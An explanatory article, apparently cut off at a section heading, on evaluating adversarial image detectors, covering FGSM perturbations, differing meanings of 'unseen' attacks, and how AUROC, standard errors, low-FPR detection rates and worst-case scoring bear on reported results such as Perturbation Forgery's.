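# Evaluating adversarial image detectors with AUROC on gradient, GAN and diffusion attacks

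## What does an adversarial detector do, and when is an attack unseen?

An adversarial detector is a program that scores how likely it is that someone has altered an image to make a neural network err. The alterations can be too faint for a person to notice, and they work against face recognisers as well as general image classifiers. Researchers test a detector on a mix of altered and unaltered images. They usually report AUROC separately for each attack method. AUROC is the chance that a random altered image scores higher than a random unaltered one.

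Attackers can use methods that no test included, so researchers put most weight on "unseen" attacks, those whose images were not used to build the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one of the widest tests of this kind, with 19 attacks on photographs and faces. Many of these attacks compute their changes from the classifier's gradients, others use a generator network or a diffusion model, and a few are physical objects such as stickers and glasses. Wang and colleagues' detector scored above 0.9 against all of them. The significance of this result depends partly on what the detector had already been given, and papers in this field define "unseen" quite differently.

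### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is one made so that a model misclassifies it while a person sees nothing wrong. The best-known example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. Their target model, meaning the classifier they wanted to mislead, was GoogLeNet. It labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures. The original is a natural image, meaning one that no attack has altered. Some attacks generate an adversarial image instead of editing an existing picture.

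The noise looks random but is not. For every colour value in the picture, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the classifier's error, and then moved the value by a fixed amount in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters of the target model and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how each colour value affects the error, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each effect. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. For the panda it was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

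A common budget in detector tests is 4/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step becomes 1/255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to move up to four steps in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range.

Such small changes can matter because the attacker can make them to every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs can change by up to ε and the weights have average size m, the best attack shifts the sum by εmn. For this image and a budget of 4/255, that is about 2,361m, while moving a single value across its whole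 range shifts the sum by only about m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Wang and colleagues use 4/255 for every attack that has a budget, and *USAD* (2026) still reports tests at that level. Some attacks have no such budget. For example, one that paints make-up onto a face may change some pixels a great deal and leave the rest alone. The budget described here limits the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), while other attacks limit the overall size of the change (ℓ1 or ℓ2) or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0).

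### What detection does that other defences do not

One way to protect a classifier is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial images to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Another defence, purification, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. Wang and colleagues object that adversarial training may lower accuracy on natural images, and that cleaning can smooth away fine texture that the classifier needs. Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy, though. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiments, it reduced a digit network's error rate on natural images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

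A detector gives an image a score without changing the image or the classifier. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding system has to do something else with the image. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face recognition system that calls in a human when it detects a possible attack while verifying someone's identity. The detector does not recover the right answer, so it is most useful where such a fallback exists.

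In *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) say that one advantage of detection is that it barely reduces accuracy on natural images. This holds only if false alarms are rare, because the target model never classifies a natural image that the detector rejects. But when Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) retested eight detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, one flagged more than a fifth of the natural images in a reduced version of ImageNet.

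An adversarial detector is usually described as a filter in front of the target model that passes on only the inputs it accepts. The detector of Wang and colleagues fits this description, since it is a separate network that takes only the image as input. Metzen and colleagues instead attached a small network to one of the classifier's middle layers, where it read the classifier's activations. Activations can contain useful evidence of an attack, but a detector that reads them is specific to one classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) is an attempt to transfer such detectors from one network to another.

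### What the attacker knows

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A gray-box attacker has access to the target classifier, including its gradients, but knows nothing about the detector. A white-box attacker has access to both and can search for an image that the classifier misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

Other papers use "white box" and "gray box" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In their 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues use these terms only for what the attacker knows about the classifier. Their gray-box attacker knows the training data but not the network, and has to build a substitute to attack. They describe knowledge of the detector separately, as zero, limited or perfect. Wang and colleagues' gray-box attack is therefore a white-box attack by a zero-knowledge adversary in the review's terms. Metzen and colleagues call the same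 attacker "static", and use "dynamic" for one who also has the detector's gradients.

Metzen and colleagues tested a dynamic attacker on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, letting it divide its effort between the classifier and the detector. With a budget of a single step out of 255, some divisions reduced the detector to near guessing and the classifier to below 30% accuracy. A detector trained against such attackers stayed above 70% accuracy at every division they tried. *GraphRectify* also notes that attacks designed around a detector have often bypassed detectors that had looked reliable.

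The ImageNet scores that Wang and colleagues report for gradient-based attacks come from tests with gray-box attackers. These attacks are "unseen" because the detector was given no images from them before testing. The attackers also did not take the detector into account, but the term "unseen" does not cover this.

### From known attacks to unseen ones

The early detectors were trained on the attacks they would face. Metzen and colleagues took a trained classifier, made an adversarial copy of every training image with one attack, and trained their small network to tell the copies from the originals. This worked surprisingly well, given that people could not see the difference. They then tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives the accuracies for ten ImageNet classes, where guessing would score 0.5. The "Iterative" attack repeats FGSM in small steps, and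 DeepFool pushes an image across the nearest boundary between two classes.

| Detector trained on | FGSM | Iterative (ℓ∞) | Iterative (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative (ℓ∞) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative (ℓ2) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
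| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The test set had only 500 natural images, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the larger gaps are clear. A detector trained on FGSM did nearly as well on the iterative version of that attack, but not much better than guessing on one form of DeepFool. A detector trained on DeepFool transferred to all the other attacks. Metzen and colleagues concluded that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly, and those trained on iterative attacks did better.

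Other detectors from 2017 and 2018 also relied on examples of particular attacks, which is Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of them. This reliance can fail badly, as one of the eight detectors in the 2021 review shows. It measured statistical regularities of natural photographs and was trained only on PGD, an iterative attack that starts from a random point near the image. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.9% of FGSM images at a budget of 16/255. But when PGD itself was run under an ℓ1 limit instead of a limit on the largest change, the detector caught only 8% of the attacked images at one setting. It also flagged 6.6% of natural images, so at that setting it had in effect stopped distinguishing the two.

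Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that the detectors they tested "lack generalization", and recommended more work on detectors that learn from natural images alone. Their results show that training this way is not enough by itself, since MagNet, which trains on natural images and flags whatever it reconstructs poorly, caught only about 10% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 on average. Later papers took up the generalization problem and made performance on attacks outside the training data their main claim.

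### Different meanings of "unseen"

In the strictest sense, every attack is unseen if the detector's builders used no attack images at all. MagNet meets this condition, at least as the 2021 review set it up. Its networks learned to reconstruct natural images, and its alarm threshold was set to flag a small, fixed share of natural images.

More often, researchers train a detector on one or two attacks and test it on others. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains on one of four attacks and tests on the other three. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains on FGSM-type and PGD images and reports accuracies between 93.5% and 97.5% on four other attacks. Such results are more impressive when the test attacks differ more from the training attacks. BIM, a standard test attack, is FGSM applied repeatedly, and PGD is roughly BIM with a random start. A detector trained on FGSM and tested on BIM therefore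 faces a new method that produces much the same kind of noise.

Holding out a whole family of attacks can avoid this problem. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains its detector only on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, which work without access to the classifier's internals, then does the reverse. The paper also trains a detector on a mixture of attacks and scores it on each of them, but does not call that result "attack-agnostic", because the detector was trained on examples of every attack in the test.

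That last caution applies to much older work. In the 2021 review, two of the eight detectors were trained on 70% of the test images and tested on the remaining 30%, with the same attack in both sets. Only the images were new, so these scores cannot be compared directly with MagNet's. In other papers, something else is new. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) separates seen from unseen adversarial patches, so it holds out a patch rather than an attack method. *USAD* uses one network's features to detect adversarial images made against another, so the unfamiliar part is the target model.

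### Where Perturbation Forgery stands

Wang and colleagues used one attack, FGSM, to develop a detector that they say can catch any unseen attack. For each dataset, they ran FGSM on natural images and subtracted the originals to get 1,000 samples of pure FGSM noise. They estimated the average noise and how it varies, then used these estimates to generate many variations. Adding parts of this artificial noise to natural images produced the pseudo-adversarial images used to train the detector. The training data included no finished FGSM images, but the artificial noise was derived from FGSM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling FGSM the "one seen attack".

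The dependence shows up in their own experiments. On CIFAR-10 they varied the number of noise samples and tested the detector against PGD. AUROC was 0.83 with the smallest number and over 0.99 with larger ones, and they put the minimum for an effective detector at about 500. A method that did not depend on the attack would have no such minimum. But the choice of attack used to produce the noise seems to matter little, since the scores on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.99 when other starting attacks replaced FGSM.

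The claim is therefore that a sample of one attack is enough to catch many others, which is weaker than catching them without a sample of any attack. In practice this makes almost no difference to a defender, since FGSM is public and takes a single step to run. It matters more for interpreting the scores. BIM and PGD are listed as unseen attacks, but both are derived directly from FGSM, so a detector that recognizes FGSM noise well should also score high against them.

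Attacks that use generator networks or diffusion models are a harder test because their noise is distributed differently, concentrated in the detailed and eye-catching parts of a picture and faint in the background. These attacks were unseen in the sense that no images from them were used in training. But Wang and colleagues knew about the noise pattern and imitated it by confining their artificial noise to small, detailed regions. They would not have that advantage against a future attack whose noise follows a different pattern.

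## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

Wang and colleagues use AUROC as their primary metric, and it is still the primary metric in *GraphRectify*, from October 2026.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks images, without using a threshold. This makes scores easy to compare between papers. But a detector in use needs a threshold to decide whether to flag each image or let it through, and AUROC alone does not show how many attacks it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

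### From scores to a curve

Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight images, with higher scores meaning more suspicion:

- natural images: 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70
- adversarial images: 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90

A threshold of 0.60 flags every image that scores 0.60 or more. That includes three of the four adversarial images, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 75%, and one of the four natural images, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 flags the last adversarial image, but also a second natural image.

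| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these points, plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. AUROC is the area under the curve. In this example, the areas are 0.125 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 0.219 over the second quarter and 0.5 over the remaining half, which add up to 0.844.

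Counting pairs gives the same number. Four natural and four adversarial images make 16 pairs. The adversarial images at 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all four natural ones, which makes eight correct pairs, and the one at 0.60 outscores three. The one at 0.40 outscores two and ties with a third, and a tie counts as half. The total is 13.5 out of 16, or 0.844. As a formula, with s for the score:

AUROC = P(s_adversarial > s_natural) + ½ · P(s_adversarial = s_natural)

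The two methods give the same result because each natural image takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the average height of the curve over that quarter is the share of adversarial images that score higher than that image. The area under the curve is the average of these shares.

Radiologists used AUROC long before adversarial detectors existed. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it with 109 CT scans that a reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The area was 0.893, and about a tenth of the pairs were ties because there were only five ratings. Ties are rarer with detectors based on neural networks, which usually give much finer scores. Hanley and McNeil stressed that the pair interpretation holds whatever the score distributions. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area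 Under the ROC Curve*, examined AUROC as a measure for machine learning.

### Scores of 0.5 and below

A detector that assigns scores at random ranks half of the pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.5. A perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair backwards, rating the adversarial image as more natural than the natural one.

A reversed ranking still contains information. A defender who knew that only one attack would ever come could flag low scores instead of high ones and turn an AUROC of 0.15 into 0.85. But the same detector may rank images from other attacks correctly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Zhang and colleagues' detector, EPS-AD, had an AUROC of 0.9674 on one GAN-based attack but 0.1507 on the diffusion-based attack Diff-PGD. Reversing its scores would have raised the second AUROC to 0.8493 but lowered the first to 0.0326, so the defender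 would have to know which attack had produced an image before interpreting its score.

A detector could also flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. This would catch reversed attacks, but it would add false alarms at the low end, where there were none before. If half of an attack's images score above every natural image and the other half score below every natural image, AUROC is exactly 0.5, even though flagging both extremes would catch them all. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore shows that the scores rank attacked images above natural ones no better than chance, but the scores may still separate the two.

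### Why researchers use it

The main argument for AUROC is that researchers don't know where a published detector will be used. A bank that verifies customers' faces and a website that sorts holiday photographs would choose different thresholds, and a paper cannot report results for every threshold. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) describes this as the usual justification in anomaly detection, but questions it. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so researchers cannot improve their results by picking a convenient one.

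AUROC also does not depend on the scale of the scores. One detector may output a probability and another an unbounded distance, but only the order in which the scores rank the images matters. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists this and independence from the threshold as AUROC's two advantages.

The ratio of natural to adversarial images doesn't affect AUROC either, apart from sampling error. Wang and colleagues tested with equal numbers of each, and their AUROC scores would have been about the same with ten times as many natural images. Accuracy, the share of all images that a detector labels correctly, does depend on this ratio. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

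Finally, AUROC makes good use of a small test set. A thousand natural and a thousand adversarial images form a million pairs, and all of them count towards the AUROC. The false alarm rate at a strict threshold depends on only the few natural images with the highest detector scores.

### How precise is a published score?

A different sample of images would give a slightly different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation. For an AUROC of θ measured on n_A adversarial and n_N natural images, it is:

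SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n_A − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_A · n_N) }

Q₁ is the chance that two random adversarial images both outscore a random natural one, and Q₂ is the chance that one adversarial image outscores two natural ones. The exact values depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the distribution makes little difference in practice, and that these approximations tend to overstate the error slightly:

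Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)  and  Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

A reader can therefore estimate the standard error from just the published score and the number of images. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares this shortcut with DeLong's method, which uses every individual score. Across forty tests of drug-docking software, the two agreed closely, and the largest disagreements came from tests with very few positive cases.

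Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial images for each gradient-based attack on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For an AUROC of 0.99 with 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean images, Q₁ is 0.9802, Q₂ is 0.9850 and θ² is 0.9801. The three terms in the square brackets are then about 0.010, 0.098 and 4.920. Their sum divided by a million is 0.00000503, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 0.0022. For an AUROC of 0.92, the standard error is 0.0064. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 0.99 could reflect a true value between roughly 0.986 and 0.994, and a score of 0.92 one between 0.907 and 0.933.

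The formula assumes that the natural and adversarial images are separate samples. If the adversarial images are altered copies of the natural images in the same test, the two sets of scores may be correlated, and the result is only approximate.

Even rough standard errors are enough to settle some comparisons. Wang and colleagues introduce their paper with a table that compares detectors of unseen attacks by their scores on a single attack, MIM, an iterative attack with added momentum. Their own detector scored 0.9931 and EPS-AD scored 0.9918, a gap of 0.0013. The standard errors of the two scores are about 0.0019 and 0.0020, so if the scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0028. Two equally good detectors would then show a gap of 0.0013 or more over half the time.

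The result also depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues' detector beat EPS-AD on only two of the eight attacks in the main ImageNet100 comparison, and MIM is one of them. On BIM, EPS-AD led by 0.9998 to 0.9911. The 0.0087 gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

#### Two detectors, one set of images

When two detectors score the same images, treating the results as independent is too pessimistic. An image that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other, so some of the sampling error cancels out. The variance of the difference, as given in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, is:

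V(θ₁ − θ₂) = V(θ₁) + V(θ₂) − 2C(θ₁, θ₂)

C is the covariance of the two estimates. It grows as the detectors agree more about which images are difficult, and it can't be calculated from the published AUROC scores. Someone with the detectors' scores for individual images can use DeLong's test, which estimates the covariance directly, or resample the images many times and recalculate both AUROCs each time. The software package *pROC* resamples 2,000 times by default.

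Wang and colleagues give no such test for the MIM comparison. With 1,000 images per class, a gap of 0.0013 would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation between the two AUROC estimates were at least about 0.95. Such a high correlation seems unlikely for two detectors that work in quite different ways.

#### Retraining the detector

AUROC varies with training as well as sampling. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so a different random seed produces a slightly different detector. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with five seeds and report that the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0033 across nine attacks on ImageNet100, and from 0.0008 to 0.0024 on CIFAR-10.

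The largest value, 0.0033, is for MIM. Retraining the detector therefore typically changes its score on that attack by more than twice its 0.0013 gap to EPS-AD. Wang and colleagues used pretrained models for EPS-AD and report no spread for it. The seed results support their claim that the method is consistent, since a variation of 0.003 around 0.99 is small, but they don't justify ranking it above EPS-AD on MIM.

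### Detection at a low false positive rate

An AUROC of 0.98 means that 2% of the pairs are in the wrong order, but the share of attacks a detector catches at a low false alarm rate depends on which pairs those are. A detector that scores 2% of adversarial images below every natural image and ranks everything else correctly can catch 98% of attacks with no false alarms. If the detector's only errors are instead that it scores 2% of natural images above every adversarial image, its AUROC is also 0.98. But at a threshold that flags only 1% of natural images, it catches no attacks, because every adversarial image scores below that threshold.

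Real detectors can differ in a similar way, though less extremely. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) tested five detectors on CIFAR-10 against an attack that shifts and rotates images. NSS, which measures statistical regularities of natural photographs, had an AUROC of 0.885. LID, which compares an image's activations with those of its neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.880. But at the thresholds where each caught 95% of the attacks, NSS also flagged 38.8% of natural images and LID flagged 58.1%.

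Škvára and colleagues argue that the left end of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare, may be the most important part for anomaly detection. AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, including rates of 50% or 80% that no one would accept. Experts told them that antivirus software can tolerate a false positive rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, versions of AUROC that emphasised low false positive rates matched practitioners' needs better.

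Researchers have already debated this in membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed judging methods by their TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier ones did poorly by that standard. Later work adopted the proposal. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports results for two methods that both have an AUROC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, although one has a much higher TPR at very low FPRs.

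#### What 0.99 and 0.92 might mean

If a paper gives only AUROC, a reader can estimate the TPR by assuming a shape for the scores. The simplest assumption is that natural and adversarial scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. If the means are d standard deviations apart, then:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)  and  TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top 1%. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of 3.29, which gives a TPR of about 83%. The following table illustrates this assumption with calculated values, not measurements.

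| AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 37% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

In this illustration, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses almost two thirds of the attacks at 1% FPR, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 misses about one in six, although both scores look high on a scale that ends at 1.

#### The rates for Perturbation Forgery

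Wang and colleagues measured detection rates for nine gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10. At 1% FPR, their detector caught between 97.6% and 98.7% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack, and 98.3% on average. These rates are higher than the bell-curve assumption predicts. For PGD, the AUROC of 0.9965 would suggest a TPR of about 93%, but they report 98%. Apparently the detector gives few natural images very high scores.

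They do not give the same rates for ImageNet100, which is a significant gap because the detector's AUROC there falls to about 0.92 on the two diffusion-based attacks. The 37% in the table may be far too low for those attacks, just as the assumption was too pessimistic for PGD, but the published AUROC scores are not enough to tell.

### When few images are adversarial

Even with a TPR of 98% at 1% FPR, most of a detector's alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. The detector catches 98 of these, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 natural images, which is 999 false alarms. Only 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. A person who checks every alarm, as in the face recognition example of Metzen and colleagues, will look at about ten harmless images for each attack they find.

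In a test with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Hanley and McNeil deliberately kept the mix of cases out of their measure. They wanted AUROC to describe how well a test can tell two groups apart, and they listed the real proportion of diseased patients and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error as separate matters. AUROC's independence from the class ratio is an advantage when comparing detectors, but it also means that AUROC does not show how many false alarms to expect.

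The proportion of adversarial images varies between systems, and 1 in 1,000 is only an example. If 1 image in 10 is adversarial, about 92% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If adversarial images are rarer than 1 in 1,000, fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

At a fixed rate of attacks, lowering the FPR makes alarms more reliable. With one adversarial image in 1,000 and a TPR of 98%, about half of the alarms would be correct at an FPR of 0.1%, and about 91% at 0.01%. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) aimed for an FPR of 0.1% and measured 27 false alarms among 100,000 natural images in their own test. Their detector caught 99.97% of the images from a 40-step PGD attack. With one such attack in 1,000 images, about 79% of its alarms would be correct.

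Such a result needs a large test set. With 1,000 natural images, a threshold set for a 1% FPR depends on about ten of them. At an FPR of 0.01%, the same 1,000 images would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms, and seeing none would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. With 100,000 images, Wan and Yang could put an upper limit of 0.037% on their detector's FPR, at 95% confidence. Testing whether a detector meets the antivirus standard of 1 in 10,000 takes at least tens of thousands of natural images.

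### Choosing one threshold for every attack

Someone who does not know which attack to expect has to use one threshold for all of them. That threshold can be chosen by fixing the FPR on natural images, as the 2021 review did for MagNet. A 2026 detector based on sparse autoencoders does the same, with a target of 2%. This controls only the false alarm rate, and the TPR still depends on the attack.

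Wan and Yang used a more careful version, setting thresholds on 50,000 natural images with a target FPR of 0.1%. Their rule lets only about 38 of those images exceed the threshold, so the probability that the true FPR is above the target is at most 5%. If the rule allowed 50, which is exactly 0.1% of the images, the true FPR could easily be above the target by chance. The guarantee holds only if later images are the same kind as those used to set the threshold.

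The right target depends on how harmful each type of error is. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, a 2019 paper on combining medical test results, notes that screening requires a very low FPR, while a test for a fatal disease may allow somewhat more false alarms in exchange for a very high TPR. Biometrics uses its own pair of error rates to describe the same trade-off.

Each AUROC score compares one attack with the natural images at every possible threshold, so it does not show how well a single threshold works across attacks. Wan and Yang's results show how much this omission can matter. They tested eight detectors that protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against five attacks with a budget of 3/255, using one threshold per detector for all the attacks. The table gives TPRs for five of the detectors. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step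 size, and CE and DLR are two measures of the classifier's error. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 13.8% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.3% | 15.8% |
| Feature Squeezing | 21.5% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
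| CSR | 76.6% | 93.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 99.0% | 77.3% |
| Test-time padding | 95.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Test-time padding, which looks for changes in the model's response when an image gets a border, caught nearly all the attack images except those from APGD-DLR, where it missed about four in ten. The two APGD attacks differ only in the error measure they try to increase. CSR, which uses frequency filtering, dropped from 98.8% on APGD-CE to 18.6% on APGD-DLR, while Defend-CLIP caught over half of the APGD-DLR images but almost none of the APGD-CE images. No single attack was hardest for all the detectors, so a test with only one or two of these attacks could have ranked them misleadingly.

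VoteAlign's own results are impressive, but Wan and Yang trained it on PGD images with the same budget, and the other attacks in the table are closely related to PGD.

Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a single threshold can work for Perturbation Forgery on all nine attacks. They also report accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The detector labelled 98.6% of natural images correctly, an FPR of 1.4%, and its accuracy on the attacks ranged from 95.3% to 99.2%.

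These figures are not fully consistent with the ones for 1% FPR. Allowing more false alarms cannot lower the share of attacks that a detector catches, yet for BIM, Wang and colleagues report 98% at 1% FPR and 96.5% at the looser threshold. Three other attacks show similar mismatches. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different images or different training runs. The mismatches are only one to three percentage points, so they do not change the overall conclusions, but they are as large as some of the gaps between detectors that researchers treat as progress.

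#### Thresholds on unfamiliar images

A threshold can also fail when the natural images change. Wan and Yang set thresholds for an FPR of 0.5% on ImageNet, then ran the detectors on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. GeoLID, a detector that combines scores from several layers of the network, flagged 57% of the natural satellite images. When they reset the threshold on satellite images, the FPR fell to 0.2%, but the TPR also fell, from 84% to 29%. Resetting the threshold would not change the AUROC on satellite images, because AUROC does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

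*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) raises a related objection about detectors of images unlike the training data, for which AUROC is also the standard measure. A detector that gives natural images a score of 0.50 and suspicious ones 0.51 has an AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The first leaves almost no room for error in choosing the threshold. The paper proposes another measure, the area under the threshold curve, which penalises poor separation. Because this measure counts the size of the gap, it depends on the scale of the scores, which AUROC does not.

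### The average and the worst attack

Many papers summarize their results with an AUROC averaged over attacks. In *AEGIS* (2026), the average over five kinds of attack is 91.8%, with 96.1% on FGSM, 94.2% on PGD and 88.3% on geometric attacks. This average describes performance when each kind of attack is equally common, but attackers have no reason to use each kind equally often. If they can find out which attack works best, the lowest score is more relevant than the average.

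In Wan and Yang's tests, test-time padding caught 90.6% of adversarial images on average across attacks, but only 59.1% of APGD-DLR images. An attacker who used only APGD-DLR would get through about four times as often as the average across attacks. Adding more easy attacks to the test would raise the average detection rate without improving detection of APGD-DLR images.

Granese and colleagues take this idea further by testing the detector against the worst attack on each image. They alter the same natural image with several attacks, discard the results that fail to mislead the classifier, and credit the detector only if it flags all the rest. In effect, each image gets the lowest of its remaining adversarial scores, and they calculate AUROC from those. They group the attacks by type and size of perturbation. One group contains 13 attacks on each image, according to a follow-up, *A Minimax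 Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023).

The attacks in a group include versions of the same method that try to increase different quantities. Most attacks maximise the classifier's error on the correct label. Granese and colleagues added three other objectives, including Gini impurity, which changes the image to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. A detector's AUROC can depend on the objective. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. Against attacks on CIFAR-10 that limit the total change (ℓ1), its average AUROC was about 0.93 for three of the objectives, but only 0.735 for Gini impurity.

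Worst-case scoring lowered the results of all five detectors. KD-BU, which combines a density estimate with the network's uncertainty, averaged between 0.70 and 0.74 on the individual ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10. When it had to catch all of them, its AUROC fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. NSS lost about five points at most, and MagNet about two. Averaged over all the groups of attacks on CIFAR-10, no detector scored above 0.72.

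A detector's worst-case score can be slightly higher than its score for one of the attacks in the group. Feature Squeezing, for example, scored 0.754 in the worst case but 0.735 on the Gini impurity attack. This can happen because the two scores cover different images. The score for a single attack leaves out images on which that attack fails, but the worst-case score includes them if another attack in the group succeeds.

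The number of attacks in a group also strongly affects the worst-case score. If a detector caught 90% of the images from each of 13 attacks and its misses were independent, it would catch all 13 versions of an image only about 25% of the time. In practice the drop is smaller because the misses overlap, since some images are hard to protect against any attack. Granese and colleagues attribute the low scores in their largest groups partly to the number of attacks. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between detectors tested on the same list of attacks.

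Whether this standard is too harsh depends on the attacker. Someone who knows nothing about the detector and can submit an image only once cannot pick the version that will get past it, so their chances are closer to the average over the attacks they might use. Someone who can keep submitting new versions needs the detector to miss only one, which is what the worst-case score measures. Many online services allow repeated attempts, so the worst-case score is probably the better guide for them.

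All of these measures still depend on which attacks are in the test. Škvára and colleagues found that AUROC, its low-FPR versions and the other measures that use labelled anomalies were all uninformative when the anomalies used to compare detectors differed statistically from later ones. Reporting TPR at a low FPR makes a result easier to apply, but only to attacks that resemble those in the test.

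## Which attacks and datasets make up the tests?

Wang and colleagues tested Perturbation Forgery on 19 attacks, 13 against classifiers of everyday photographs and six against face recognisers. They ran each face attack on only one dataset, and none of the face attacks uses diffusion. The scores depend on how researchers treat failed attacks and noisy but harmless images.

### Gradient-based attacks

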